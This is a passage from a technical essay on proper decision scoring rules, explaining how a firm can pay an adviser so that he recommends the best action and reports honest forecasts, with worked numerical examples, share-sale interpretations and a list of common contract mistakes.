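He doesn't gain from this lie either. If nothing else is at stake, he may well tell the truth, and the firm loses nothing by asking. But a slight outside motive, such as wanting the project financed, is enough to determine what he reports. Hudson notes that predicted probabilities can be valuable in their own right, and counts the failure to elicit them among the drawbacks of paying an adviser according to utility. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) therefore presents the rules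 of Oesterheld and Conitzer as a partial workaround for the case of a single adviser.

Ordinary forecasting has no such limit. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) describes how to elicit a variance together with a mean. The forecaster reports the average of the quantity and the average of its square, and the variance is the average square minus the square of the mean. For Launch this gives 60 − 36 = 24. If the mean is known, a score can elicit the variance alone, because among distributions with the same mean the variance and the average square differ only by a constant. No proper decision scoring rule can make the adviser careful about which of these distributions to report.

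Unlike an ordinary forecaster, the adviser can choose which distribution he will be tested on. Suppose the firm charged him the squared error of his forecast for the square of the profit. For Launch the squared profit is either 0 or 100, so even an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 2,400, compared with zero for Wait.

### Two outcomes with the same utility

Suppose a profit of 10 can come from either home sales or exports, and the firm values both equally. It might still want to pay the adviser differently depending on the source, perhaps to reward him for predicting it. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the firm cannot do this with a proper rule if the forecast gives both outcomes a positive chance and, as before, its mean lies between the extremes.

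Take a forecast with a 0.4 chance of no profit, 0.3 of a profit from home sales and 0.3 of a profit from exports. Let s₀, s_H and s_E be the payments that this forecast earns in the three cases. Now consider two advisers who both see a 0.6 chance of earning 10. One is sure that any profit would come from home sales, and the other is sure that it would come from exports. Their beliefs have the same mean as the forecast, so each would expect as much from submitting it as from reporting his own belief. Honest reports with equal means earn equal pay, so the two advisers also expect the same as each other:

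0.4 s₀ + 0.6 s_H = 0.4 s₀ + 0.6 s_E.

Therefore s_H = s_E. The general proof makes the same comparison, but it uses another outcome from the forecast, instead of zero profit, to bring both beliefs to the required mean.

If the firm instead paid the adviser a tenth of the profit, plus 0.1 whenever the profit came from home sales, he would expect to earn 0.55 from an action with a 0.50 chance of succeeding at home and 0.51 from an action with a 0.51 chance of succeeding abroad. He would therefore recommend the first action, which has the lower expected profit.

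The principal can therefore simplify the contract by asking for a mean instead of a distribution and paying according to the utility she obtains, regardless of which outcome produced it. A similar argument shows that, for a given report, the payment must be a straight-line function of that utility.

### Outcomes that the adviser calls impossible

The theorem covers only reports that give positive probability to every outcome the adviser considers possible. Suppose he believes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) but reports (0.4, 0, 0.6), which gives a profit of 5 zero probability. The mixture argument then fails, because any mixture that includes his true belief gives a profit of 5 positive probability.

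In the triangle, the false report is at the end of the line of equal mean. A plane that touches G in the middle of a level stretch must be level along that stretch, since otherwise it would rise above G on one side. At the end of the stretch, the plane can slope downwards, and a downward slope lowers the payment for the false report.

The firm can use this by paying the adviser a tenth of the profit and fining him 1 if an outcome occurs to which his forecast gave zero probability. If he reports honestly, he expects never to pay the fine. The fine can only reduce his expected payment from a false forecast, so the rule stays proper. In the example, if he ruled out a profit of 5, his expected fine would be 0.4.

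The fine gives the firm only limited information. An adviser who considers a profit of 5 impossible loses nothing by giving it a probability of 0.4, so he can always protect himself by giving every outcome a positive probability. The firm can therefore believe him when he reports a zero, but it learns nothing from a positive number. The fine also doesn't make small reported probabilities accurate. If his belief is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), he can report (0.3995, 0.001, 0.5995), which has the same mean, without any expected loss.

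The firm also cannot pay him to rule outcomes out without distorting his recommendation. Suppose it added 0.02 for each outcome he correctly declared impossible. If Launch had a 0.51 chance of earning 10 and otherwise earned nothing, he would expect 0.51 + 0.02 = 0.53 from recommending it. Wait rules out two outcomes and would earn him 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54, so he would recommend Wait even though Launch has the higher mean. A fine is compatible with good recommendations because honest advisers do not pay it, but any bonus that honest advisers collect makes some actions more attractive than others with the same mean.

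The logarithmic score includes an infinite fine of this kind, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Chen and colleagues exclude it because they consider only finite payments.

### Actions certain to have the best or worst result

The theorem also leaves out actions whose expected utility is the highest or lowest possible. If only one outcome has that utility, the mean already determines the whole forecast. For example, if the highest possible profit is 10, a mean of 10 implies that a profit of 10 is certain. If several outcomes share that utility, as with home sales and exports, actions with a mean of 10 can still give those outcomes different probabilities. The squeeze argument then works from only one side, because no action has a mean above 10.

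It might seem that the firm could pay for detail there. Suppose it pays a tenth of the profit, with special terms for a forecast that puts the chance of a profit of 10 from one named source at 1. Such a forecast earns a bonus of 1 if it is right and a fine of 1,000 if there is no profit. Consider an adviser who sees a 0.9995 chance of earning 10 from home sales and a 0.0005 chance of earning nothing. If he is honest, he expects about 1.00. If he claims that home sales are certain to bring in 10, he expects

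0.9995 × 2 − 0.0005 × 1,000 ≈ 1.50.

A larger fine would deter him, but not an adviser who saw an even smaller chance of failure. If payments are finite, the honest score for a certain 10 cannot jump above the honest scores for actions that are almost certain to yield 10. Those actions have means just below the maximum, where equal means must earn equal pay, so the same must hold at the maximum.

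The exclusion therefore makes no difference in the version without evidence if all payments are finite, as they are in Oesterheld and Conitzer's model. The bonus would be safe if the adviser faced an infinite fine whenever an outcome forecast as certain failed to occur. The worst outcomes matter less anyway, because an adviser with good incentives recommends an action that is certain to lead to the worst result only when every other action is too.

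### Accuracy as a tie-breaker

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention another way around this limit, which changes what the adviser wants. Suppose he receives money and points, and cares about points only when two reports would earn him the same expected amount of money. The firm pays him a tenth of the profit and awards points by the Brier score.

The profit share makes him recommend Launch, however many points Wait would bring. Once he has chosen Launch, his expected money is 0.6 whatever he forecasts, so he maximizes his expected points by reporting exactly (0.4, 0, 0.6). If two actions had the same mean, he would recommend the more predictable one, which would not lower the firm's expected profit. The firm therefore gets both the best action and the full distribution.

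Such preferences are called lexicographic because they rank options the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The theorem still applies to the money, which must be equal for honest forecasts with equal means, but it doesn't restrict the points in this way.

A single payment cannot reproduce this because, as *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* (2021) points out, no real-valued utility function can represent a lexicographic order. Suppose the firm paid the profit share in dollars and a tenth of a cent for each point. If Launch had a 0.5004 chance of earning 10 and otherwise earned nothing, its mean would be 5.004. The adviser would expect 0.5009 from recommending it and 0.5010 from recommending Wait. Paying less per point narrows the range of near-ties in which he gives the wrong advice, but never eliminates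 it.

The 2021 paper compares forecasts using pairs of scores in lexicographic order, and anyone who grades forecasts can choose to do the same. Getting an adviser to follow that order is harder, because he would have to refuse any number of points if they cost him any fraction of a cent in expected pay. If he could exchange the points for money, or would give up even a little money for them, he would add the two rewards together and the theorem would apply to the total.

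## Principals who do not maximise expected utility

The adviser could misstate everything but the mean without losing pay because the firm cared only about the mean. If the firm also dislikes risk, it no longer values all actions with a mean of 6 equally, so the adviser's pay can differ between them. Chen and colleagues work out which principals, including those who do not maximise expected utility, can get an honest recommendation. Some of these principals can also elicit the whole distribution.

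### When a score can elicit the preferred action

Write q₁ ≺ q₂ if the principal strictly prefers the outcome distribution q₂ to q₁. A weak utility representation of her preferences is a function G that assigns a number to every distribution, such that

q₁ ≺ q₂ implies G(q₁) < G(q₂).

An ordinary utility representation must also give equal numbers to distributions between which she is indifferent. A weak one may rank them either way.

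The adviser recommends an action, or a lottery over actions, and forecasts the resulting distribution of outcomes. The principal follows the recommendation and pays him S(p, i) for forecast p and outcome i. Chen and colleagues call S a recommendation rule if, whatever the adviser believes, every recommendation that maximises his expected pay is one the principal would most prefer if she shared his beliefs. A flat fee is not a recommendation rule. The adviser needs to know only the payment formula, not the principal's preferences.

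Their main result is that, with at least two actions, a recommendation rule exists exactly when the principal's preferences have a weak utility representation G that is convex and subdifferentiable. Subdifferentiable means that at every distribution some plane of finite slope touches G and lies nowhere above it. A convex function always has such a plane at distributions that give every outcome positive probability, so this condition matters only at distributions that rule out some outcome.

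Suppose first that the principal has such a G. She can pay the adviser by the proper score built from it. If he makes a recommendation that leads to q, he does best to forecast q, and his expected payment is G(q). He therefore chooses the recommendation with the highest G. She cannot strictly prefer another available recommendation, because it would then have a higher G.

For the other direction, suppose that S is a recommendation rule. Let V(q) be the most that an adviser can expect to earn if his recommendation leads to q:

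V(q) = max over p of Σ qᵢ S(p, i).

Like the honest expected score of a proper rule, V is the upper edge of straight lines, so it is convex and subdifferentiable.

If V did not represent her preferences, there would be two distributions with q₁ ≺ q₂ but V(q₁) ≥ V(q₂). Suppose the adviser believes that Launch leads to q₁ and that every other action leads to q₂. If he recommends launching with probability t, his expected pay is at most t V(q₁) + (1 − t) V(q₂) by convexity, and this is at most V(q₁). Recommending Launch for certain is then among his best-paid reports, although she prefers q₂. This contradicts the assumption that S is a recommendation rule, so V represents her preferences.

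Convexity also means that a lottery over actions never has a higher G than the best action in it, so the principal can always ask for a single action.

### When the principal can also learn the distribution

If G is strictly convex, any false forecast of the recommended action's outcome also lowers the adviser's expected pay, so the principal can elicit both the best action and the full distribution of its outcomes.

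Chen and colleagues leave open whether other principals can do this too, but their definition rules it out. If an adviser believes that every action leads to the same distribution q, all recommendations pay him equally well, and the definition requires q to be his only best forecast. Since q could be any distribution, S must be strictly proper for ordinary forecasts, so the expected score from an honest forecast is strictly convex. By the argument above, that expected score also represents the principal's preferences. Their other open question, which preferences have a strictly convex representation, is harder.

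Expected utility has a strictly convex representation when there are only two outcomes. If p is the chance of success, p² ranks actions in the same order as p, is strictly convex, and gives Othman and Sandholm's quadratic rule. With three or more outcomes, any convex representation of expected utility must be constant along every line of equal mean utility, as the previous section showed, so it cannot be strictly convex. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that Chen and colleagues did not work out what an expected-utility maximiser could learn along with the recommendation. By the previous section's result, it can learn only the mean utility of the recommended action.

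A principal who values predictability for its own sake can learn more than one who maximises expected utility. Paying the adviser a tenth of the profit plus a Brier bonus led the adviser to recommend Wait, which was bad advice for a firm that wanted profit. But if the principal values an action at a tenth of its mean profit plus Σ pᵢ², Wait is the better action, and the same contract gets her both the right recommendation and an accurate distribution.

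So can a firm that ignores small differences in profit. Suppose it strictly prefers one action to another only if the mean profit is more than 0.1 higher. No ordinary utility function fits these preferences, since the firm is indifferent between means of 5.00 and 5.08, and between 5.08 and 5.16, but not between 5.00 and 5.16. A weak representation does exist:

G(p) = mean profit + 0.15 Σ pᵢ².

With three profit levels, the sum of squares lies between 1/3 and 1, so the bonus can differ by at most 0.1 between actions. It never outweighs a difference in mean profit that the firm cares about, and it makes G strictly convex. The firm learns the full distribution and gives up at most 0.1 in expected profit, not counting what it pays the adviser.

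### A firm that dislikes variance

Chen and colleagues don't work out the case of a firm that trades profit against risk, but it follows from their theorem. Suppose the firm values an action at m − kv, where m is its mean profit, v is its variance, and k is a positive number. To apply the theorem, one has to check that this value is convex in the distribution. If the firm takes one action with probability t and another otherwise, the variance of its profit is

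t v₁ + (1 − t) v₂ + t(1 − t)(m₁ − m₂)².

The last term is the extra risk from not knowing which action will be taken. It makes the mixture worth at most the probability-weighted average of the two actions' values, so m − kv is convex.

Wang and Wu (2022), in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, explain that combining two random losses reduces variability, while choosing randomly between two distributions increases it. A firm that dislikes variance might therefore put half its money into each of two projects but object to tossing a coin to choose between them.

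The following score suits this firm, where r is the reported mean and y is the profit:

s(r, y) = y − k(y − r)².

The expected squared error is v + (m − r)², which is smallest when r equals m. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) uses this fact to express the variance as the lowest achievable expected squared error. The adviser therefore expects

m − kv − k(m − r)².

The adviser does best to recommend the action with the highest m − kv and to report its mean truthfully. In the running example, he expects 6 − 24k from Launch and 5 from Wait, so he recommends Launch only if k is below 1/24, or about 0.042. If k is 0.02, he expects 5.52 from Launch and recommends it, but if k is 0.05, he expects only 4.80 from it and recommends Wait. The firm can scale the whole payment down without changing his advice.

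With k = 0.05, the same score would lead a firm that cares only about the mean to wait when it should launch. As with the Brier bonus, lowering k makes this mistake rarer but never rules it out.

The score can also be read as paying the adviser in proportion to the firm's profit after planning costs. Suppose the firm hires staff for a profit of r, and planning for the wrong level costs it k(y − r)². Then y − k(y − r)² is what the firm has left after that cost, and m − kv is the most it can expect to have left from an action with the best choice of r.

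*Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences* (Sarver, 2018) studies people who similarly value a risky future at the highest of several expected utilities, as if they could choose their attitude to risk to suit each situation. One example is insurance with only a 50% chance of paying a claim, for which people will typically pay much less than half the price of full cover. Every principal covered by the theorem can be represented this way, because a subdifferentiable convex function is the maximum of a set of linear functions of the distribution, each of which is an expected utility.

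The firm can learn the variance as well. It asks the adviser for both the mean r and the risk-adjusted value w = m − kv, and pays

2w[y − k(y − r)²] − w².

This is the quadratic rule for two outcomes with the firm's risk-adjusted result in place of success or failure. If W is the true value of m − kv, the adviser expects

W² − (W − w)² − 2wk(m − r)².

When k is below 0.1, W cannot be negative for profits between 0 and 10, so the adviser does best by recommending the action with the highest W and reporting both numbers truthfully. The firm can then calculate the variance as (r − w)/k. With k = 0.02, an adviser who claims that Launch has no variance reports w = 6 instead of 5.52 and expects to lose 0.48², or about 0.23.

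With three profit levels, the mean and variance determine the whole distribution. With four or more, different distributions can have the same mean and variance, and the firm is indifferent between them. The mixture argument from the previous section applies to those distributions, so the firm cannot in general penalise an adviser for reporting one when another is true. A firm that cares only about the mean cannot elicit the variance either.

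### Preferences that no score can serve

The theorem excludes any principal who strictly prefers some mixture to each of its parts. Suppose a firm likes risk and values an action at its mean payoff plus 0.1 times the variance. The action Wait is worth 5, and an action with a 0.3 chance of earning 10 and a 0.7 chance of earning nothing is worth 3 + 2.1 = 5.1. A fair coin toss between them has a mean of 4 and a variance of 11.5, so it is worth 5.15 and the firm would like the adviser to recommend it. But V is convex under any score, so recommending the toss never pays the adviser more than recommending the better-paid of the two actions, and he can always earn as much by recommending a single action as by any other report.

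Economists call a taste for mixtures "convex preferences", although it rules out a convex representation. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) models people who randomise on purpose because they prefer the resulting lottery. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) tested how common this is in an online experiment with 900 participants. Participants first built a mixture of two lotteries, and later divided the weight between their mixture and one of the original lotteries. Someone who wanted the mixture should have put all the weight on it the second time. Less than 15% of observations fitted this pattern, allowing for some rounding, while about 75% fitted a noisy choice between the two original lotteries. The participants were individuals choosing between lotteries, not firms choosing projects, but the result suggests that a taste for mixtures is fairly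 uncommon.

A score may not exist even if the principal never prefers a mixture. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) notes that some preferences that favour mixing have no concave representation. Reversing such a preference gives one that never favours mixing but has no convex representation.

A firm that ranks actions by their median profit has this problem. The median of a mixture is never above the higher of the two medians, so the firm never strictly prefers a mixture. With two outcomes, the chance of success represents its preferences well enough. With profits of 0, 5 and 10, no convex G does:

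- The distributions with a median of 5 fill a whole region of the triangle. G cannot be level there, because a convex function that is level over a region is lowest there, and distributions with a median of 0 have to be lower still.
- Two distributions with a median of 5 must therefore differ in G by some amount d. Every distribution with a median of 10 then has to exceed every distribution with a median of 0 by more than d.
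- If a profit of 5 is almost impossible, moving a tiny probability from 0 to 10 takes the median from 0 to 10. G would have to rise by d over an arbitrarily small step. Since it is convex, it would have to keep rising at least that fast until a profit of 10 was almost certain, which would take it above any finite limit.

The firm could instead rank actions by the average of the worst half of their outcomes. This value is convex, and reversing the sign of a loss function in *Isotonic regression for functionals of elicitation complexity greater than one* (2021) gives a suitable score. The adviser reports a median x and receives x minus twice the amount, if any, by which the profit falls below x. For Launch, the worst half consists of a 0.4 chance of nothing and a 0.1 chance of 10, which averages 2. An honest report of x = 10 pays him 10 − 2 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 in expectation, compared with 5 for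 Wait, so he recommends Wait, which this firm prefers.

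## Building a score for a reported mean

A firm that wants only to maximize expected profit can motivate an adviser to be careful about just two things, the action he recommends and his forecast of its mean utility, so it may as well ask for nothing else. The adviser recommends an action and reports his forecast as a number r. The firm takes the action, obtains a utility y, and pays him s(r, y). Statisticians have long known which scores elicit a mean in ordinary forecasting. Some of these also work for decisions once the firm removes the parts that would distort the recommendation.

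### Scores for a mean that nobody can influence

Suppose the adviser forecasts a quantity that he cannot affect, such as next year's rainfall. Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild conditions, the scores that make an honest mean his best report are exactly those of the form

F(r) + F′(r)(y − r) + h(y).

Here F is a convex function, F′ is its slope, and h can be any function of the outcome. Statisticians call this the Bregman form. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) states the theorem for penalties and sets h(y) = −F(y), so that a perfect forecast has a penalty of zero. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) relies on the same result.

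The first two terms give the height, at y, of the line that touches F at r. The average height of a straight line depends only on the average of y, so the earlier argument for proper scores also applies to the mean. If the true mean is m, the forecaster's expected score from these terms is at most F(m), and he reaches that maximum by reporting m. The average of h does not depend on his report, so it does not affect his forecast.

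With F(r) = r² and h(y) = −y², the score is −(y − r)², the negative squared error. Gneiting notes that, apart from its scale, this is the only score of the Bregman form that depends on the error y − r alone.

Other familiar measures of error elicit something other than the mean. The average absolute error, for instance, is smallest when the forecaster reports the median. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew the process and always forecast the true mean had an average absolute error of 0.97, while a pessimist who said 0.05 every day had 0.96. The statistician correctly ranked ahead on squared error, with 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61.

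### What the decision setting removes

Unlike a forecaster of rainfall, an adviser can change the average of h(y) by recommending a different action. The firm therefore has much less freedom in choosing h.

Suppose the adviser reports a mean of 6, and let s₀, s₅ and s₁₀ be what he then receives if the profit is 0, 5 or 10. Launch, with its 0.4 chance of 0 and 0.6 chance of 10, has a mean of 6. So does an action with a 0.8 chance of 5 and a 0.2 chance of 10. Honest reports of equal means must earn equal pay, so

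0.4 s₀ + 0.6 s₁₀ = 0.8 s₅ + 0.2 s₁₀.

This simplifies to s₅ = (s₀ + s₁₀)/2. The payment for a profit of 5 must be halfway between the payments for profits of 0 and 10, so the three payments lie on a straight line when plotted against profit.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove the general case in the same way. They compare any gamble with a guaranteed outcome equal to the gamble's mean. They mix each with the same third outcome, in proportions that bring the overall mean to r. The expected payment for reporting r must be the same under both mixtures, so it must be the same for the gamble as for its mean. This holds for every gamble only if the payment is affine in y, meaning a straight-line function of y.

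The line must not slope downwards either. If the payment for a report of 6 fell as profit rose, an adviser who believed that Launch had a mean of 6 and Wait a lower one could recommend Wait, still report 6, and expect a higher payment than if he were honest.

The first restriction leaves only h(y) = a + by. The firm can absorb this into F by adding a + br to it, which leaves

s(r, y) = F(r) + F′(r)(y − r), where F is convex and never falls.

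Every such score is proper for the same reason as with two outcomes. An adviser who honestly reports a mean of m has an expected score of F(m), which is highest for the action with the highest mean. We called this expected score G in earlier sections, and here we write it as a function of the mean alone.

Removing h is not always enough. Gneiting lists the QLIKE penalty, y/r − log(y/r) − 1, among the scores for positive quantities. Reversing its sign and dropping the log y term leaves 1 − log r − y/r, which is affine in y but decreases as y rises. An honest adviser would expect −1.79 from Launch and −1.61 from Wait, so would recommend Wait. If the firm knows that every mean is at least 1, it can repair the score by adding y, which makes the slope 1 − 1/r.

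### Squared error without the square

Multiplying out the squared error gives

−(y − r)² = −y² + 2ry − r².

The term −y² is the h that the decision setting forbids. Without it the firm pays 2ry − r², which comes from F(r) = r². An adviser who reports honestly expects minus the variance under the first score and the square of the mean under the second:

| Report | Expected −(y − r)² | Expected 2ry − r² |
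|---|---|---|
| Launch, honest mean of 6 | −24 | 36 |
| Launch, reported as 7 | −25 | 35 |
| Wait, honest mean of 5 | 0 | 25 |

Both scores charge the adviser 1 for overstating Launch's mean by 1, so they penalize that error equally. They differ by the average of y², which is 60 for Launch and 25 for Wait. Squared error deducts this amount from his pay, so he loses 35 more for Launch than for Wait, which outweighs the 11 he would gain from the higher mean.

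The firm cannot fix the problem with squared error by using another function of the error. A payment that depends only on y − r is affine in y only if it has the form a + b(y − r). If b is positive, the adviser does best by reporting the lowest mean he can, and if b is zero, he receives a flat fee.

The score 2ry − r² can reward the worse recommendation when mean profits are negative, because an honest report of r earns r² on average, and r² falls as r rises towards zero. Suppose the firm must close a plant and can do it in two ways, with mean profits of −1 and −3. Honest reports earn the adviser 1 and 9 on average, so he recommends the closure that loses more. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume positive means when they present the simplest strict rule, which for a single decision is half of this score, ry − r²/2.

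The firm can meet that condition by shifting its utilities before using the score. If no outcome is worse than −10, it adds 10 to every profit and asks for the mean of the shifted profit. The two closures then have means of 9 and 7 and earn the adviser 81 and 49. The shift raises every action's mean by the same amount, so it does not change which action is best.

If the firm knows that at least one option has a positive mean, it can instead leave the utilities unchanged and refuse negative reports. An adviser who recommends a project with a mean of −3 then does best to report zero, which pays him nothing, so he would earn more by recommending an option with a positive mean.

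### Selling shares at a rising price

Collecting the terms that multiply y turns the score into

s(r, y) = q(r) y − c(r), where q(r) = F′(r) and c(r) = r F′(r) − F(r).

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret this as a sale in which the adviser, by reporting r, buys q(r) shares in the principal's project for a total price of c(r). One whole share pays the full utility y, so 0.06 of a share is a 6% stake. The first section's scheme, which gives the adviser a fixed tenth of the profit, is the case where q is always 0.1 and the price is zero.

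The 2ry − r² score would make the adviser's stake far too large, since at r = 6 he would hold twelve times the firm's profit. Dividing it by 200 changes none of his incentives and gives

q(r) = r/100 and c(r) = r²/200.

The firm's choice of q determines the price, apart from a fixed fee that applies to every report. Raising the report from 5 to 6 buys one more percent of the project. An adviser who expects a profit of 5 values that percent at 0.05 and must not gain by buying it, so it must cost at least 0.05. An adviser who expects 6 values it at 0.06 and must not lose by buying it, so it can cost at most 0.06. Adding up these limits in steps of 0.1 from a report of 0 to a report of 6 puts the total price between 0.177 and 0.183. As the steps get smaller, both bounds approach 0.18, which is c(6).

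By the same reasoning, when the adviser raises his report slightly above r, he pays for the small slice he adds at a price of r per whole share. The price therefore starts at zero and rises as he buys. A whole share is worth m to him, because m is the profit he expects. He gains on every slice priced below m and would lose on every slice priced above it, so he stops buying when the price reaches m, and his report is m.

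An adviser who recommends Launch and expects 6 has these choices:

| Reported mean | Stake | Total price | Expected value of stake | Expected net pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

At r = 6 he holds 6% and has paid an average price of 3 per whole share, or 0.18 in total. He expects the stake to bring in 0.36, for a net gain of 0.18. If he recommended Wait, he would stop at a price of 5, hold 5%, pay 0.125 and expect to net 0.125. Owning a stake makes him want the better project, and the rising price makes him disclose what he thinks it is worth.

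The same pattern appears in economics when a seller cannot see a buyer's valuation. There, F(m) is the buyer's surplus, which is what the purchase is worth to him minus what he pays. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* traces to Myerson (1981) the result that the quantity a truthful buyer receives is the slope of his surplus.

Ordinary forecasting has its own version of the share sale. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proves that every regular score for a mean is a weighted sum of scores for simple investment decisions. In the paper's example, Eve can put a fixed amount θ into a start-up for an unknown return y, and she should invest only if the mean return is above θ. A forecast of r amounts to accepting every such deal with θ below r. The weight on each deal is the rate at which F′ rises at θ, which in the share sale is the number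 of shares on offer at that price.

Their scores measure Eve's regret, which is the gap between her payoff and that of an investor who knows y in advance. They call the choice between payoff and regret inessential because the difference depends only on y. But the choice matters a great deal when the adviser chooses the project. An investor who knows y would keep buying until the price reached y and would net y²/200, which averages 0.30 for Launch and 0.125 for Wait. The adviser's expected regret is therefore 0.12 for Launch and zero for Wait, which are the squared errors of 24 and 0 divided by 200. The firm has to pay him his profit on the shares and not charge him for his regret.

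### Choosing how many shares to offer at each price

Any nonnegative, nondecreasing q gives a proper score, but the theory does not determine which one to use. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) describes the literature on choosing among proper scores as very sparse compared with the work on characterising them.

The adviser must hold some shares to have a reason to recommend the best project. If the firm sells nothing at prices below 5, and the best project has a mean of 4 and another has a mean of 3, he buys no shares in either and has no reason to prefer the first. A small free stake gives him an interest in the profit however low the mean is. With q(r) = r/100, the stake is zero only at a report of zero, which is enough for a strict incentive when no utility is negative. The incentive is weak near zero, however. A project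 with a mean of 0.2 earns him only 0.00015 more than one with a mean of 0.1.

The adviser has a reason to report the true mean only if q rises. Where q is level, all reports in that range buy the same stake for the same price, so he loses nothing by choosing the wrong one. If q rises throughout, every false report lowers his expected payment, and the rate at which q rises plays the same role as the weight function in the two-outcome case. *Elicitation and Decision Geometry in Single-Index Bandits* (2026) makes the same point about Bregman losses. Different convex functions F elicit the same mean, but F″, the rate at which F′ rises, determines how much weight errors get in different places.

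A steeper schedule penalizes errors more but costs the firm more. With q(r) = r/100, overstating the mean by 1 costs the adviser 0.005, and the firm expects to pay him 0.18 out of a profit of 6. With q(r) = r/10, the same error costs him 0.05, but he gets a 60% stake and the firm expects to pay him 1.80. The firm also has to keep q below 1, because above that it would pay the adviser more than the full value of any further improvement in the project.

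It can do better if it knows roughly where the mean will fall. Suppose it is fairly sure that the best project has a mean between 5 and 7. It gives the adviser 0.1% of the profit for free and offers another 10%, spread evenly over prices from 5 to 7:

| | q(r) = r/100 | 0.1% free, 10% sold at prices from 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Stake at an honest report of 6 | 6% | 5.1% |
| Expected pay for Launch | 0.18 | 0.031 |
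| Expected loss from reporting 7 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Expected gain from Launch over Wait | 0.055 | 0.026 |
| Payment if Launch earns nothing | −0.18 | −0.275 |

The second schedule penalizes a false forecast five times as heavily and costs the firm about a sixth as much. But it gives the adviser about half as much reason to prefer Launch to Wait, exposes him to a larger loss, and provides no information about the size of a mean below 5 or above 7.

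The calculation changes if the adviser has to work for his knowledge. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the score that most encourages effort when payments must stay between fixed limits. For a single mean, the best F is V-shaped, with its tip at the mean the adviser would report without any effort. The quadratic score can be arbitrarily far from this optimum, but it comes within a constant factor of the best a principal can do without knowing the adviser's initial beliefs.

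A decision score cannot use the V as it stands, because its left arm falls as the mean rises. Adding a share of the profit levels that arm and leaves a single block of shares at one price. Suppose the adviser expects 6 from Launch and 5 from Wait, and a study would tell him whether Launch's mean is really 9 or 3, with equal chances. Under q(r) = r/100, he expects a payment of 0.18 without the study. With it, he expects 0.405 if the mean is 9 and he recommends Launch, or 0.125 if it is 3 and he recommends Wait. The average is 0.265, so the study is worth 0.085 to him. If the firm instead offers him a 10% block at a price of 6, he expects nothing without the study and 0.15 with it.

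The block gives him a stronger reason to study and costs the firm less. But the firm learns only whether the mean is above 6, and if the study goes badly, he holds no shares and does not care whether the firm launches, so he again needs a small free stake. Li and colleagues prove their result for forecasts that do not affect any decision, so the levelled V may not be the best score here.

### Payments below zero

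If Launch earns nothing, an adviser who reported 6 owes the firm 0.18. The worst case under q(r) = r/100 is a report of 10 followed by no profit, which costs him 0.50. The firm can add a fixed fee of 0.50 to every payment so that he never owes anything. The fee does not change his incentives, but it raises his expected pay for Launch from 0.18 to 0.68, or about 11% of the expected profit. If the firm offered a tenth as many shares at each price, a fee of 0.05 would be enough.

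The firm could also change the constant in the other direction and charge the adviser for the right to advise. This would be harmless in Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, where the adviser cannot refuse the contract. But if the charge were 0.12, a real adviser who expected no project to have a mean above 4 would decline, because he would expect to earn only 0.08 from his shares.

### Common mistakes and how they show

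- The firm charges the reported price for every share, instead of only for the last one. His expected profit is then r(m − r)/100, which is highest at r = m/2, so he recommends Launch but reports 3. Results average about twice what he forecasts.
- The firm forgives losses instead of adding a fixed fee. Launch then pays him 0.42 or nothing if he reports 6, and 0.50 or nothing if he reports 10, so he reports 10. He would also recommend a project with a 0.4 chance of earning 10, which has a mean of only 4, over the certain 5 from Wait, because he expects 0.20 from the first and 0.125 from the second. Forecasts sit at the top of the range and the recommended projects are long shots.
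- The firm scores him by squared error. This one is hard to notice, because his forecasts are excellent. He recommends projects whose results hardly vary, and the firm never sees what it would have earned from the others.
- The firm uses absolute error. An adviser who had to forecast Launch would report its median of 10, with an expected error of 4, instead of its mean of 6, with an expected error of 4.8. If he can choose the action, he recommends Wait and makes no error at all. Gneiting cites a 2006 survey of forecasting in business in which 20% of respondents used absolute error, 45% absolute percentage error and only 6% squared error.
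- Utilities go below zero and the firm has not shifted them. The adviser recommends the option with the largest loss and forecasts that loss correctly.
- The terms depend on the action. Suppose the firm adds 0.10 whenever the adviser recommends Launch, because a launch means more work for him. He then recommends it whenever its mean is above about 2.24, although Wait would earn 5. His forecasts remain honest, so a firm that knows what Wait would earn can see him recommending projects that he himself rates lower.
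- The forecast itself changes the profit. Say that Launch earns 5.4 on average plus 0.1 for each point of the reported mean, because a confident forecast attracts customers. A report of 6 would come true on average, but under q(r) = r/100 the adviser does best to report 6.75, and the mean profit is then 6.075. His forecasts are persistently too high. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that a score which pays the decision-maker's own utility is proper if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action taken, and the share sale needs the same condition.

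## Scoring several conditional means at once

So far the firm has learned nothing between hearing the adviser's report and acting on it. Suppose it runs a sales trial before acting, and the trial will show exactly how a launch would go. The adviser gave Launch a 0.6 chance of earning 10 and a 0.4 chance of earning nothing, so he gives a strong trial a 0.6 chance and a weak trial a 0.4 chance. Launch is sure to earn 10 after a strong trial and nothing after a weak one, while Wait earns 5 either way. His best advice is therefore to launch if the trial is strong and wait if it is weak.

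The full model of Oesterheld and Conitzer allows for advice of this kind. The adviser reports the chance Q(e) of each piece of evidence e on a finite list, recommends an action for each, and forecasts the mean utility of that action if e occurs. The principal then observes one piece of evidence, follows the recommendation for it, and obtains a utility y. She pays the adviser according to his report, the observed evidence and y. Since his pay depends on the evidence, a real contract needs evidence that he can check too.

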